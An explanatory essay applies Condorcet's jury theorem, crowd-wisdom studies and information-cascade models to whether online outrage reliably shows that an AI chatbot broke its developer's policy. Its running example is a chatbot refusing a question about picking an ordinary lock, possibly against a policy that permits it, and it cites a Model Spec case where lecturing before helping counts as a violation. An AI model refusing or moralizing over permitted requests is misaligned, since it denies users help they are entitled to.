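# Public Backlash as a Judgment of AI Behavior: Crowd Wisdom, Cascades and Outrage

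## Public backlash, AI policies and the jury theorem

A public backlash against an AI system is a burst of condemnation of something the system did, mostly on social media and within a few days. Participants often make the factual claim that the system broke its developer's own rules, and onlookers often take the size of the crowd as proof. A theorem about majority votes, published in 1785 by the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet, supports the idea that the size of a group can count as evidence. If each voter is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters judge independently, then a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer than a smaller one, and a very large group almost certainly reaches it. Condorcet was writing about assemblies, and his theorem applies to an angry crowd online only as far as the crowd meets these conditions.

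Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to pick an ordinary door lock, and the chatbot refuses. The user posts a screenshot of the exchange and adds that the developer's published policy allows questions like this one. Within two days, several thousand people reply or repost, nearly all agreeing that the chatbot broke the developer's rules. A few are locksmiths. Some have read the policy, but most have not, and only the user has seen what came before the screenshot in the conversation.

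### The developer's policy

A developer's policy is the set of written rules that a company publishes or uses for how its AI system should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its policy the Model Spec and first published it in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes two kinds of rules. Hard rules, most of them prohibitions, apply whatever a user asks for, while defaults apply unless a user asks for something different.

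The Spec also includes a worked case in which a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI marks an answer that sets out the plan as compliant, and one that dwells on the ethics of selling tobacco before getting to any plan as a violation. Many readers might prefer the second answer, but it is still a breach, because a breach is an output that departs from the developer's policy, whether or not the policy is a good one.

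The current version of the Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganization around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, presents a different kind of policy for the Claude models, a long document that explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. Reasons leave more room for interpretation than rules do, so a dispute over whether Claude breached its constitution is probably harder to settle than one over OpenAI's hard rules.

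Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always comply. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may fall short of the constitution. OpenAI says that training can lag behind a new version of the Spec, accidentally teach the wrong behavior, or generalize in unintended ways, and that it cannot cover every situation. OpenAI also writes the Spec to run up to about three months ahead of its models' current behavior. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a suite of test scenarios that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. It is therefore never absurd to claim that a model has violated its company's policy, and someone with the right materials can check the claim.

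To check whether the lock-picking refusal complied with the Spec, someone would have to find the rule that covers the request, establish whether it is a hard rule or a default, and read the whole conversation. Newsroom America reports that the October version of the Spec has a new subsection on how earlier messages, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants. If the user had written ten messages earlier that his former wife had changed the locks on him, the refusal might comply, but a cropped screenshot would leave out the reason. OpenAI also notes that the Spec covers only the model, not the rest of the product, which has its own monitoring and enforcement. A refusal could come from one of those other layers and look the same in a screenshot.

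### Three complaints in one crowd

In the replies to the screenshot, one person argues that the policy permits general information about locks, so the refusal must be a malfunction. Another writes that only a company of nannies would forbid such a question. A third says they cancelled their subscription because the chatbot has been getting duller for months. A count of angry replies adds these people together, even though they are answering different questions.

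A breach complaint is that the output departed from the developer's policy, a policy complaint is that the policy itself is bad, and a product complaint is that the user dislikes the product. Of the three, only the breach complaint is a verdict, and only its correctness depends on what the developer's policy says. A judgment that the output did not breach the policy is also a verdict.

Lumping the complaints together counts some votes for "no breach" as evidence of a breach. The person who blames the nannies is assuming that the chatbot followed its rules, yet people cite that reply, along with the other condemnations, as proof that it broke them. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 1,000 replies consist of 400 breach complaints, 350 policy complaints and 250 product complaints. A news story would report 1,000 people against the company. Of those, 400 think the chatbot broke its rules,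 perhaps 350 think it didn't, and 250 express no view.

Political philosophers have met the same problem in elections and referendums. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss the 2016 British referendum on the European Union. A vote can be correct or incorrect if it expresses a judgment about whether membership is better for the country, but not if it only expresses a preference for remaining or leaving. The ballot asked whether the country "should" remain, which can be read either way. Voters in a referendum at least have a written question to answer, whereas people who repost something have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) attributes much of the difficulty in political votes to this kind of ambiguity, since there may well be a correct answer once it is clear which question voters are answering.

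Complaints about the policy itself are still worth taking seriously. There may be facts about which rules a chatbot ought to have, and a crowd could be right about them. OpenAI treats such complaints as useful and has made many changes to the Spec in response to public feedback. But even if a crowd is right that the rules are bad, that doesn't show that the chatbot broke them.

### Condorcet's theorem

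Condorcet's 1785 *Essai* is 495 pages long, and Urken's *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai* counts it among the most cited and least read works in voting theory. Its jury theorem was largely forgotten after Condorcet's death, until Duncan Black's work in 1958 brought it back to the attention of political scientists. In its modern form, the theorem applies to a group choosing between two alternatives by majority vote, and it rests on three assumptions.

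The jury theorem assumes that there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. For a verdict on the lock-picking refusal, the developer's policy supplies that answer if its text is definite enough, which it may not be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objected that many of the new examples in the October version have obvious answers and so fail to teach what OpenAI wants in hard cases, which are presumably the ones people fight over. The answer also has to stay the same while the crowd is judging. When a model's behavior conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI may change either one. If an outcry leads a company to rewrite a rule, the earlier output still has to be judged by the version in force when the model produced it.

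The theorem also assumes that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. In this literature, a person's competence is the probability of judging a yes-or-no question correctly. Condorcet's original theorem requires everyone to have the same competence, and it must be above one half.

Finally, the judgments must be independent, meaning that one judge being right makes it no more or less likely that another is right. Judgments can fail to be independent even if the judges never talk to each other, because the same misleading screenshot can lead them all to the same mistake. Later theorems use weaker assumptions than independence but reach weaker conclusions.

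With the assumptions in place the calculation is short. Take an odd number of judges, n, each with competence p. A majority is right when at least m = (n + 1)/2 of them are right. The chance that exactly k judges are right is C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k people out of n. Adding up every case in which k reaches a majority gives the formula that 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) sets out for beginners:

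P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from m to n

Three judges with a competence of 0.55 show how it works. The chance that all three are right is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or 0.166. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.408. Together that makes 0.575, a small gain on the 0.55 of a single judge. Larger groups gain much more:

| Competence of each judge | 1 judge | 11 judges | 101 judges | 1,001 judges |
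|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.16 | under 0.001 |

A larger group does better here because luck evens out. Of 1,001 judges with a competence of 0.55, about 551 will be right on average, and that number will seldom vary by more than about 30. For the majority to be wrong, the number of correct judges would have to fall short by about 50. Of 11 judges, about six will be right on average, which is a bare majority, so one fewer correct judge would make the majority wrong.

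In the lower row, the same arithmetic makes larger crowds less reliable. If each judge is right with probability 0.45, luck evens out across many judges and most of them are nearly certain to be wrong. A majority of 1,001 judges then has less than one chance in a thousand of being right. MathWorld concludes that the best jury in such cases is a single person. Only a small difference in competence separates the two situations. At a competence of 0.51, a majority of 1,001 judges is right about 74 percent of the time, and at 0.49 about 26 percent of the time. Urken notes that Condorcet repeats throughout the *Essai* that the competence of the voters matters more than any other feature of a voting system.

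In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the French mathematician Laplace described some conditions under which ordinary people's chance of being right would fall below one half. This can happen when an assembly knows little about its subject, when the subject needs delicate handling, or when the truth runs against established prejudice. The majority is then probably wrong, and a larger assembly makes an error more likely. These conditions could plausibly apply to the lock-picking refusal. Most of the people replying have not read the policy, and the rule may depend on context that the screenshot leaves out. If many of them already believe that chatbots refuse too much, they will tend to see a wrongful refusal whether or not there was one.

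Dietrich and Spiekermann report a theoretical counterargument that systematic incompetence should not last, because a person who notices that he is usually wrong can become usually right by reversing all his judgments. This reasoning is sound only if people find out whether their judgments were right. Somebody who reposts a screenshot and moves on within days may never learn whether the chatbot breached a policy.

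The jury theorem gives the chance, before anybody has voted, that the majority will be right, but an observer of a backlash already has the opinions and wants to know how probable a breach is. Suppose that breach and no breach were equally likely to begin with, and that each judge has the same chance p of being right in either case. By Bayes' rule, each independent verdict of "breach" then multiplies the odds of a breach by p/(1 − p), which is about 1.22 when p is 0.55, and each verdict of "no breach" divides the odds by the same number. For a given p, the odds therefore depend only on the margin between the two camps. At 0.55, a margin of ten gives odds of about 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.88, whether the verdicts stand at 10 to 0 or at 505 to 495.

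A backlash is hard to read as a vote because usually only the objections are visible, not the approvals. People who saw the lock-picking screenshot and thought the refusal was fine had little reason to post about it. Several thousand condemnations could therefore reflect a lopsided majority or the more vocal half of an evenly split crowd, and the total alone doesn't show which.

### Averages and majorities

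Popular accounts of the wisdom of crowds tend to begin with Galton's *Vox Populi* (1907), which reported on a competition at a Plymouth livestock show where people paid sixpence each to guess the dressed weight of an ox. Galton took the median of the 787 legible guesses as the voice of the people and found it within one percent of the true weight. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, used Galton's worksheets to correct some slips. The median was 1,208 pounds, and the ox's weight and the mean guess were both 1,197 pounds.

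This remarkable result depends on averaging. A guess at a weight can be too high or too low by any amount, so a guess that is 50 pounds too high offsets one that is 50 pounds too low. No individual guess needs to be close, as long as the guesses are independent and the errors have no overall lean, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the doubtful one in theorems of this kind. On a yes-or-no question, all mistaken votes are wrong in the same way and cannot cancel each other, so the majority is right only if correct votes outnumber mistaken ones.

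Galton's own cards show that averaging guesses and taking a majority vote can give different answers. The one competitor who guessed the correct weight, 1,197 pounds, ranked 353rd from the bottom, so 352 people guessed too low and 434 too high. If the organizers had asked only whether the ox weighed more than 1,200 pounds, and everybody had answered in keeping with their card, a majority would have wrongly said yes. The mean was right because the low guesses were further off than the high ones, and a vote would have discarded that information. Public judgment of a chatbot's refusal works like a majority vote, because people judge only whether the output was a breach, which leaves no estimates to average. People who cite the ox in support of a backlash are therefore relying on averaging that does not happen in a backlash.

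The care with which the competition gathered its judgments does bear on backlashes. Galton remarked that the guesses were free of passion and the influence of oratory, that the fee kept out jokers, and that the prize gave everybody a reason to try. He also counted butchers and farmers among the competitors. A correspondent, Perry-Coste (1907), thought he had understated this. *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum* suggests that the great majority probably worked with cattle for a living, so that Galton had recorded the voice of experts and not of the people. If so, the Plymouth crowd had the competence that Condorcet's theorem requires, and since people wrote their guesses on separate cards, their judgments were probably close to independent as well.

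The people replying to the lock-picking screenshot paid no fee and could win no prize. Most of them read other people's opinions before giving their own, and some may have gone along with the replies above them, which economists call an information cascade. By Urken's account, part of Condorcet's *Essai* deals with assemblies whose members influence one another's votes, and with members who vote in bad faith. The lock-picking case probably has a correct answer, which lies somewhere in the policy and the full conversation. It is harder to be sure of Condorcet's assumptions that voters are competent and independent, but evidence about how people behave can help show whether they hold when judgments spread online.

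## The view that a large backlash is a reliable verdict

People who treat several thousand angry replies as proof of a breach can draw on serious political theory. Epistemic democrats are philosophers who value democracy partly because large groups tend to reach correct decisions, not only because a vote treats everyone fairly. Hélène Landemore defended the rule of the many on these grounds in *Democratic Reason* (2013), and Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann have stressed how little each voter needs to know for a large group to do well. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives an example of Condorcet's theorem in which each voter has a 0.51 probability of being right, and a majority of 100,000 voters is right with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

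An epistemic democrat could apply the same reasoning to the lock-picking refusal. Nobody who replies needs to be an expert on the policy. A locksmith knows that shops sell lock picks openly, a frequent user remembers the chatbot answering a similar question last month, and somebody else has read the rules. A single reviewer at the company might know only one of these things. Replies also let people share what they know. When one person posts the relevant passage of the policy under the screenshot, everybody who reads it becomes more likely to judge correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, diverse groups gain most from discussion because their members have more sources to share.

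Asking experts instead would require knowing who they are. The philosopher David Estlund rejected rule by a competent few, arguing that nobody can identify the competent beyond reasonable doubt. A headcount at least doesn't require deciding whom to believe in a thread where anyone can claim to be a locksmith.

### Common causes

The argument's weakest assumption is that the judgments are independent. They would not be independent even if nobody in the crowd copied anybody else, as Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate with a panel of economists. At the end of 2007, a government asks its economic advisers whether a recession is imminent, prevents them from talking to each other, and adopts the majority view. If the published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will wrongly answer no. The economists may also share a mistaken theory about how to read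 the figures. Even weather that gives them all headaches could make them wrong together.

A common cause, in this literature, is anything that influences more than one person's judgment, while a private cause, such as one adviser's bad night's sleep, influences only one. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other but doesn't remove common causes. Everyone who judges the lock-picking refusal sees the same cropped screenshot, under the same caption claiming that the policy allows the question. Many of them may also believe that chatbots refuse too much. If the company had annoyed its users with a price rise the week before, that would be a common cause too, although it has no bearing on whether the refusal was a breach.

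Common causes usually make people right together or wrong together. In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) considers a case where we learn that 99 of 100 voters were wrong. Their mistakes make it very likely that the evidence was misleading, and therefore that the remaining voter is wrong too. If the voters were independent, we could infer nothing about the remaining vote from the other 99.

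### Independence against competence

We can repair the independence assumption by holding fixed the common causes of the judgments, such as the evidence the judges share. Judgments that are independent once we do this are conditionally independent. Suppose we toss a bent coin without knowing which way it bends. Each toss is a clue to the shape, and so to the other tosses. Once we know the shape, one toss gives no further information about the next. Likewise, once we know exactly what the screenshot shows and leaves out, one person's correct verdict gives no hint about whether the next person's will be correct.

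The conditional jury theorem, like Condorcet's, implies that a majority is more likely to be correct in a larger group, with a probability that approaches one as the group grows. But it needs a stronger assumption about competence. Each judge must be more likely right than wrong in every set of circumstances the theorem holds fixed, not merely on average.

The most common version holds only the correct answer fixed, so a judge must be competent both when there was a breach and when there wasn't. Somebody who calls every refusal a breach fails this condition. If, hypothetically, 60 percent of the refusals that people screenshot were breaches, this person would be right 60 percent of the time overall, but always right about the breaches and always wrong about the compliant refusals. A million people with the same habit would be no more reliable than one.

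If only the correct answer is held fixed, the screenshot, the caption and the public mood can still vary, so the judgments remain correlated. Conditional independence is believable only if these are held fixed too, but then the competence assumption becomes hard to believe. Dietrich illustrates how easily people overlook this with a panel of judges in a criminal court. The judges seem competent in a case drawn at random from many, because highly misleading evidence is rare and a judge is usually right. They seem independent in one particular case, because once its evidence is taken as given, nothing links one judge's vote to another's. But in a particular case, an innocent defendant may be shouting "I am guilty" to protect the real murderer, and then most of the judges will probably be wrong.

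People who rely on a backlash can make the same mistake. They may argue that users can usually tell when a chatbot breaks its rules, which is a claim about many screenshots, and that everyone who looked at this screenshot made up their own mind, which is a claim about one. Even if both claims are true, Condorcet's conclusion doesn't follow.

Dietrich adds that an observer usually cannot find out whether the judges are competent on the case at hand. If the observer sees that the evidence points strongly toward guilt, then either nearly all the judges are right or nearly all are wrong, but the observer can't tell which without knowing whether the defendant is guilty. The lock-picking screenshot plainly suggests a breach, so we should expect near-unanimous replies whether or not there was one. Unlike Dietrich's observer, someone watching an AI backlash can sometimes discover that a screenshot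 is cropped, and so possibly misleading, without first knowing whether the AI did anything wrong.

### Larger crowds, better but fallible

Dietrich and Spiekermann keep conditional independence but weaken the competence assumption. Judges may be incompetent in some circumstances, as long as they tend to be competent, meaning that their competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by the same amount. For example, a competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as 0.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the result the competence-sensitive jury theorem. Larger groups are still more likely to be right, but their reliability approaches a limit, which is below one unless the circumstances always favor the truth. The limit is the probability that the circumstances favor the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral.

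A worked example shows how much this changes. Suppose that the circumstances of a screenshot are clear with probability 0.7, in which case each judge has a competence of 0.6. With probability 0.3 they are misleading, because of a crop or a false caption, and each judge has a competence of 0.4. (These figures are invented.) One person is then right with probability

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

For a larger group, we use Condorcet's formula to replace 0.6 and 0.4 with the chance that a majority is right when each judge has that competence. The bottom row of the table shows the result Condorcet's theorem gives for independent judges with the same overall competence of 0.54.

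| | 1 judge | 11 judges | 101 judges | 1,001 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear circumstances | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 | over 0.999 |
| Misleading circumstances | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |
| Both, weighted 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Condorcet, all at 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The crowd is better than a single person, so the epistemic democrat is right that the number of judges matters. But nearly all of the benefit comes from the first hundred judges. Beyond that, a larger crowd is only more certain to be right when the circumstances are clear and wrong when they are misleading. The crowd can never be right more than 70 percent of the time.

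Better evidence raises this ceiling. Suppose the user posts the whole conversation, and this cuts the probability of misleading circumstances from 0.3 to 0.1. The ceiling rises to 0.9, and a group of only 11 judges is right with probability 0.70, the same as an unlimited crowd that saw only the crop. Dietrich and Spiekermann draw a similar lesson for democracies, where education and discussion can raise the limit on how well a large electorate does, but adding voters cannot.

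In this example, about 60 percent of a very large crowd will call the refusal a breach if it was one and the circumstances were clear, or if it was not one and the circumstances were misleading. An observer who sees only the replies cannot tell these two cases apart. If breach and no breach were equally likely beforehand, and misleading circumstances are equally likely whether or not there was a breach, the odds of a breach are 7 to 3 (about 2.3 to 1), however many thousands of people reply. With independent judges of competence 0.55, a margin of only five verdicts would give better odds, about 2.7 to 1.

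All of this assumes that judges tend to be competent, and Dietrich and Spiekermann show what can happen if they don't. Suppose that half of all problems are easy, and each person has a 99 percent chance of being right on an easy problem and a 49 percent chance on a hard one. One person is right 74 percent of the time. A huge group is right on every easy problem and wrong on every hard one, so it is right only half the time.

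People plausibly judge AI refusals correctly more often than not across all the refusals users see, but they may do worse on the ones that cause a backlash. Those refusals looked outrageous enough to spread, and a refusal can look more outrageous when the screenshot leaves out the reason for it. If circumstances were misleading for 60 percent of widely shared screenshots, with the competences unchanged, one person would be right 48 percent of the time and a huge crowd 40 percent. Only evidence about actual backlashes could rule out this possibility.

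### Newcomers who know less

So far every judge has had the same competence under given circumstances. Without that assumption, a larger group can do worse than a smaller one even if every member is more likely right than wrong. Suppose the first three people to judge the lock-picking refusal have read both the policy and the full conversation, and each has a competence of 0.8. Their majority is right with probability 0.90. Then eight people arrive who have seen only the screenshot and have a competence of 0.51. Even if all the judgments are independent, the majority of the 11 is right with probability 0.74. With 98 newcomers instead of eight, the probability falls to 0.65, because their votes are nearly random and the chance variation in so many of them outweighs three informed votes. The probability then rises as more newcomers join, but it takes nearly 4,000 of them to bring it back to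 0.90.

The Stanford Encyclopedia treats unequal competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups are more reliable. If the competence of each new member falls toward one half quickly enough, the reliability of the majority can also fall to one half. *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?* (Berend and Paroush, 1998) gives the exact conditions under which Condorcet's theorem holds for independent judges of unequal competence. It holds, for example, if their average competence settles above one half as the group grows. The majority of a large enough group is then almost certain to be right, but 1,000 judges are not guaranteed to be more reliable than three.

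People who join a backlash later could well be less competent to judge the AI's behavior, because a screenshot often starts among people who follow the subject and spreads to people who know less about it. People may also make less effort as the group grows, since members of a large, anonymous group can feel less responsible for its judgment. Someone who sees 3,000 replies agreeing that a policy was breached has little reason to read the policy.

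Epistemic democrats have answers to this. If each larger group is a fresh random sample of the same population, its members are no less competent on average than those of the smaller group, and the larger group is again more reliable. That would suit a survey of users, but people decide for themselves whether to join a backlash. Another answer is that an observer who cannot tell the judges apart can treat them as interchangeable. For that observer, a larger majority is more reliable, though never certain, provided that the judges tend to be competent. This seems to describe an onlooker who sees only a count, but one who can also see which replies quote the policy should use that information. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, the best voting rule gives more weight to more competent judges, and even a negative weight to those who are usually wrong.

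### Partisan groups and lay fact-checkers

*The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) tested how well ordinary people judge contested questions when everyone in their group shares a political loyalty, which could push all their answers in the same wrong direction. The study consisted of two web experiments with 2,240 people, according to the online magazine Inverse. Each group contained only Republicans or only Democrats and answered factual questions that stir up party feeling, such as how much unemployment had changed during Barack Obama's presidency. Participants gave an answer, saw the average answer of others in their group, and could then revise their own. The researchers paid them according to their accuracy.

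George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019) reports that individual answers in these groups became 35 percent more accurate after the exchange. They also moved closer to the other party's answers, even though participants had never seen them. There was good reason to expect the groups to get worse. The survey *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023) cites research showing that strongly partisan people are less likely to change their minds in response to others. If the most biased members don't move while the rest move toward the average, the whole group would drift toward the biased members.

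This is evidence that a shared bias need not ruin a crowd's judgment, but it applies only partly to a backlash. The participants estimated numbers, so errors in opposite directions could offset each other, as they did with Galton's ox, whereas a verdict on a refusal is a yes or a no. Becker also pointed out that the participants had a motive to be accurate, and that groups who want to stir up controversy might behave differently. Some of the people replying to the lock-picking screenshot probably want to stir up controversy.

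Other work has found that the benefit depends on who hears whom. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experimental datasets with 2,885 participants. Whether social influence helped depended on the spread of people's first estimates and on the centralization of the network, meaning how far a few people's opinions dominate what everyone else sees. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) presents a model in which people exchange evidence and not just opinions. In the model, groups became less accurate when like-minded people exchanged a great deal of information, even when nobody reacted against opposing views. Like-minded people also exchange a lot of information on social media, so Becker and colleagues' finding may not fully extend to it.

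The other experiment comes closer to judging a screenshot. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Facebook supplied news articles that its algorithms had picked out for fact-checking, and the researchers used 207 of them. Each participant rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, spending about 36 seconds on each. Half the participants also saw the publisher's name. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles and rated them separately.

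The fact-checkers often disagreed. All three gave the same overall rating to only 49 percent of the articles, and the average correlation between their accuracy scores was 0.62 (1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking and spacing, and 0 no relation). The average rating from a politically balanced crowd of eight laypeople who saw the publisher had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66. The comparison slightly favors the laypeople, because the average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than any one fact-checker's score, but the result is still impressive for half a minute of work.

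Accuracy hardly improved once the crowd reached 26 people. Given one article that most fact-checkers had rated true and one that they hadn't, a crowd of that size who saw the publisher gave the true article the higher score 86 percent of the time. The figure was 90 to 92 percent on articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74 to 78 percent on the others. Under the competence-sensitive theorem, we would expect this plateau from people who all read the same few lines. If judging refusals is similar, a backlash of several thousand people is little more reliable than a good sample of a few dozen.

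Allen and colleagues warn that individual participants often misjudged headlines. Participants with more political knowledge agreed more with the fact-checkers. Yet a crowd drawn only from the more knowledgeable half was not significantly better than a balanced crowd of 26, though it needed fewer people to do well. So at this size, less competent raters did little harm. This is a useful correction to the arithmetic about newcomers, but the researchers averaged ratings on a scale, whereas a backlash consists only of objections.

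The researchers also assigned articles at random and balanced the raters by party. They say it is unclear whether the results would hold if users picked the items themselves, which would make coordinated attacks easier. *Trust the crowd*, a paper from 2026, reports that people who do choose tend to check claims from those with opposing views. It also describes how X, formerly Twitter, handles this in Community Notes, where users write corrections to posts. A correction appears only once users with diverse views have agreed that it is helpful, so a large number of supporters from one side isn't enough. YouTube, Meta and TikTok have since adopted or tried similar systems. This is probably the best practical support for trusting crowds, but it comes from systems that don't rely on the raw count.

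### If the community decides what the rule means

A defender of the backlash might deny that there is a correct answer independent of the crowd's verdict. On this view, a written rule has no meaning apart from how people apply it. If nearly everyone agrees that the lock-picking refusal broke the rule, then it did, just as a word means whatever its speakers use it to mean.

Jury theorems don't apply if a verdict is correct because people currently agree on it. The majority would then be right by definition, so 5,000 people would be no more reliable than five. Two crowds on different platforms could reach opposite verdicts and both be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann exclude this kind of correctness from their theorem, which requires the right answer to be a fact that doesn't depend on the votes.

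But the correct answer can depend on the community in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia allows that the standard may be a social construction, as long as society constructed it before the decision. Suppose the developer's staff, testers and users had all treated general explanations of how locks work as permitted for two years. That practice could settle what a vague phrase such as "harmful instructions" covers. People judging the refusal could then be right or wrong about the practice, and the jury theorems would apply to them under the usual conditions. Earlier answers to similar requests, and the worked examples that some developers publish, would show what the practice was.

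The rule might instead mean whatever most users would accept if asked. That is also a fact that exists before anybody replies, and a large sample of users could be a good guide to it. But a backlash is a poor sample, since the people who found the refusal acceptable mostly didn't write.

The hardest case is a new kind of request, where the policy is vague and there is no established practice. The crowd's reaction then helps make the rule, and may well determine how people read the policy from then on. But it cannot show that the chatbot broke a rule by refusing, because the rule was not yet settled.

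## The view that a backlash repeats a few early judgments

The policy may clearly settle whether the lock-picking refusal was right, and everyone who replies to the screenshot may honestly want to find out. Several thousand replies could still contain the judgments of only two or three people, because everyone after them had good reason to go along. This would be an information cascade, in which people follow earlier choices and stop using their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can happen among rational people who place no value on conformity. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model of herd behavior that year.

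One of their examples is a referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper under review. Because the referee can't judge the paper perfectly, the earlier rejection is a reason to lean toward rejecting it again. A referee at a third journal who knows of both rejections has even more reason to reject it, so a good paper could become unpublishable because of one or two early mistakes.

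### A cascade, person by person

In the basic model, people choose between two options one at a time, and each person sees what everyone before them chose. Each person also has a private clue about which option is right. The clues are equally reliable, and they are independent of each other given which option is right. Before anyone receives a clue, the two options are equally likely to be right.

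In the case of the refusal, people choose between "breach" and "no breach". One person's clue might be a memory of the chatbot answering a similar question, and another's might be a half-remembered line of the policy. This example assumes that each clue is right 60 percent of the time and leaves out what the user wrote above the screenshot. People can read the earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them.

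Ana replies first. She has only her own clue, so she says "breach" if it points to a breach and "no breach" if it doesn't.

Ben can work out Ana's clue from her verdict. If his own clue agrees with hers, he repeats her verdict. If it disagrees, he has two equally reliable clues pointing in opposite directions, so he tosses a coin.

If Ana and Ben both said "breach", Carla knows that Ana's clue pointed that way and that Ben's probably did too. Together, their clues outweigh hers, so she says "breach" even if her own clue points to "no breach". If Ana and Ben disagreed, their clues cancel out, and Carla follows her own clue, as Ana did.

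Dan sees three verdicts of "breach", but he knows that Carla would have said "breach" whatever her own clue was. He learns nothing from her verdict, so he has the same evidence from others that she had, and he ignores his own clue too. Everyone after him does the same, so the three-thousandth person to reply is still relying on Ana's and Ben's verdicts.

To see how often the crowd ends up right, assume that there was a breach. Ana says so with probability 0.6. Ben then agrees with probability 0.8, which is 0.6 for a correct clue plus half of the 0.4 for a mistaken one. They therefore start a correct cascade with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. They start a wrong one with probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.28. In the remaining 24 percent of cases they disagree, and Carla and Dan start over with the same chances. The probability that a cascade, once it begins, is correct is therefore

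0.48 / (0.48 + 0.28) = 0.632

Bikhchandani and colleagues give a general formula for the probability of a correct cascade when each person's clue is right with probability p. As the number of people grows, this probability approaches p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. With p at 0.6, that is 0.96 / 1.52, or 63.2 percent again. The other 36.8 percent of crowds settle almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has begun is below 0.1 percent, however weak the clues are.

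If Ben always trusted his own clue when the evidence was balanced, instead of tossing a coin, the result would change slightly, with about 69 percent of cascades correct. Either way, the crowd is far less reliable than 101 independent judges of the same competence, whose majority would be right 98 percent of the time. Everyone in the cascade acts sensibly. Carla, for example, is more likely to be right if she follows Ana and Ben, but by following them she withholds her own clue from everyone who comes later.

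An onlooker who knows that the replies came from such a cascade can calculate how strongly they support a finding of breach. If breach and no breach were equally likely beforehand, a unanimous cascade of "breach" makes the odds of a breach 48 to 28, or about 1.7 to 1. Two independent verdicts of "breach" from people with a competence of 0.6 would have made them 2.25 to 1.

The model also has everyone announce a verdict, whereas people who see nothing wrong with a refusal mostly scroll past it. This could make a backlash much less informative than it is in the model. If only condemnations appear, and readers mistake them for the whole record, then eventually two people will post condemnations and everyone after them will join in. This happens whether or not there was a breach, because the people whose clues pointed the other way posted nothing.

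### How cascades break

A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that a public clue slightly weaker than one person's private clue is enough, even if millions of people have joined. Suppose a thousand people have condemned the refusal, and somebody posts a passage of the policy that points mildly the other way. The passage offsets most of what Ana and Ben contributed. The next person's own clue can now tip the balance, so that person uses it, and later readers start learning from each other again.

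Repeated releases of public information make a crowd much more likely to settle on the right choice. In one calculation, a thousand people choose in turn, each with a private clue that is right 75 percent of the time. With no public information, 81 percent of the crowds are in a correct cascade by the end. The figure rises to 86 percent with an average of one public clue per thousand people, and to 98 percent with an average of ten. This suggests that in a chatbot backlash, a few people who post new evidence matter more than the thousands who post agreement.

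Bikhchandani and colleagues show that releasing a very noisy public clue before anybody has chosen can also leave some people worse off, because it makes the first person's choice less informative to the second. A company's rushed, vague statement about a refusal could have this effect.

Laboratory experiments confirm that people follow each other against their own evidence, but less reliably than the model implies. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) had groups of six people guess which of two urns the experimenters had picked. Each person privately drew a ball, which indicated the correct urn two times in three, and then announced a guess to the others. Correct guesses earned money. Many participants went along with a cascade when their own ball contradicted it. But *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports that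 more than a quarter of the choices in that situation went against the cascade. So did nearly 5 percent of the choices by people whose ball agreed with it, which no rational player would make.

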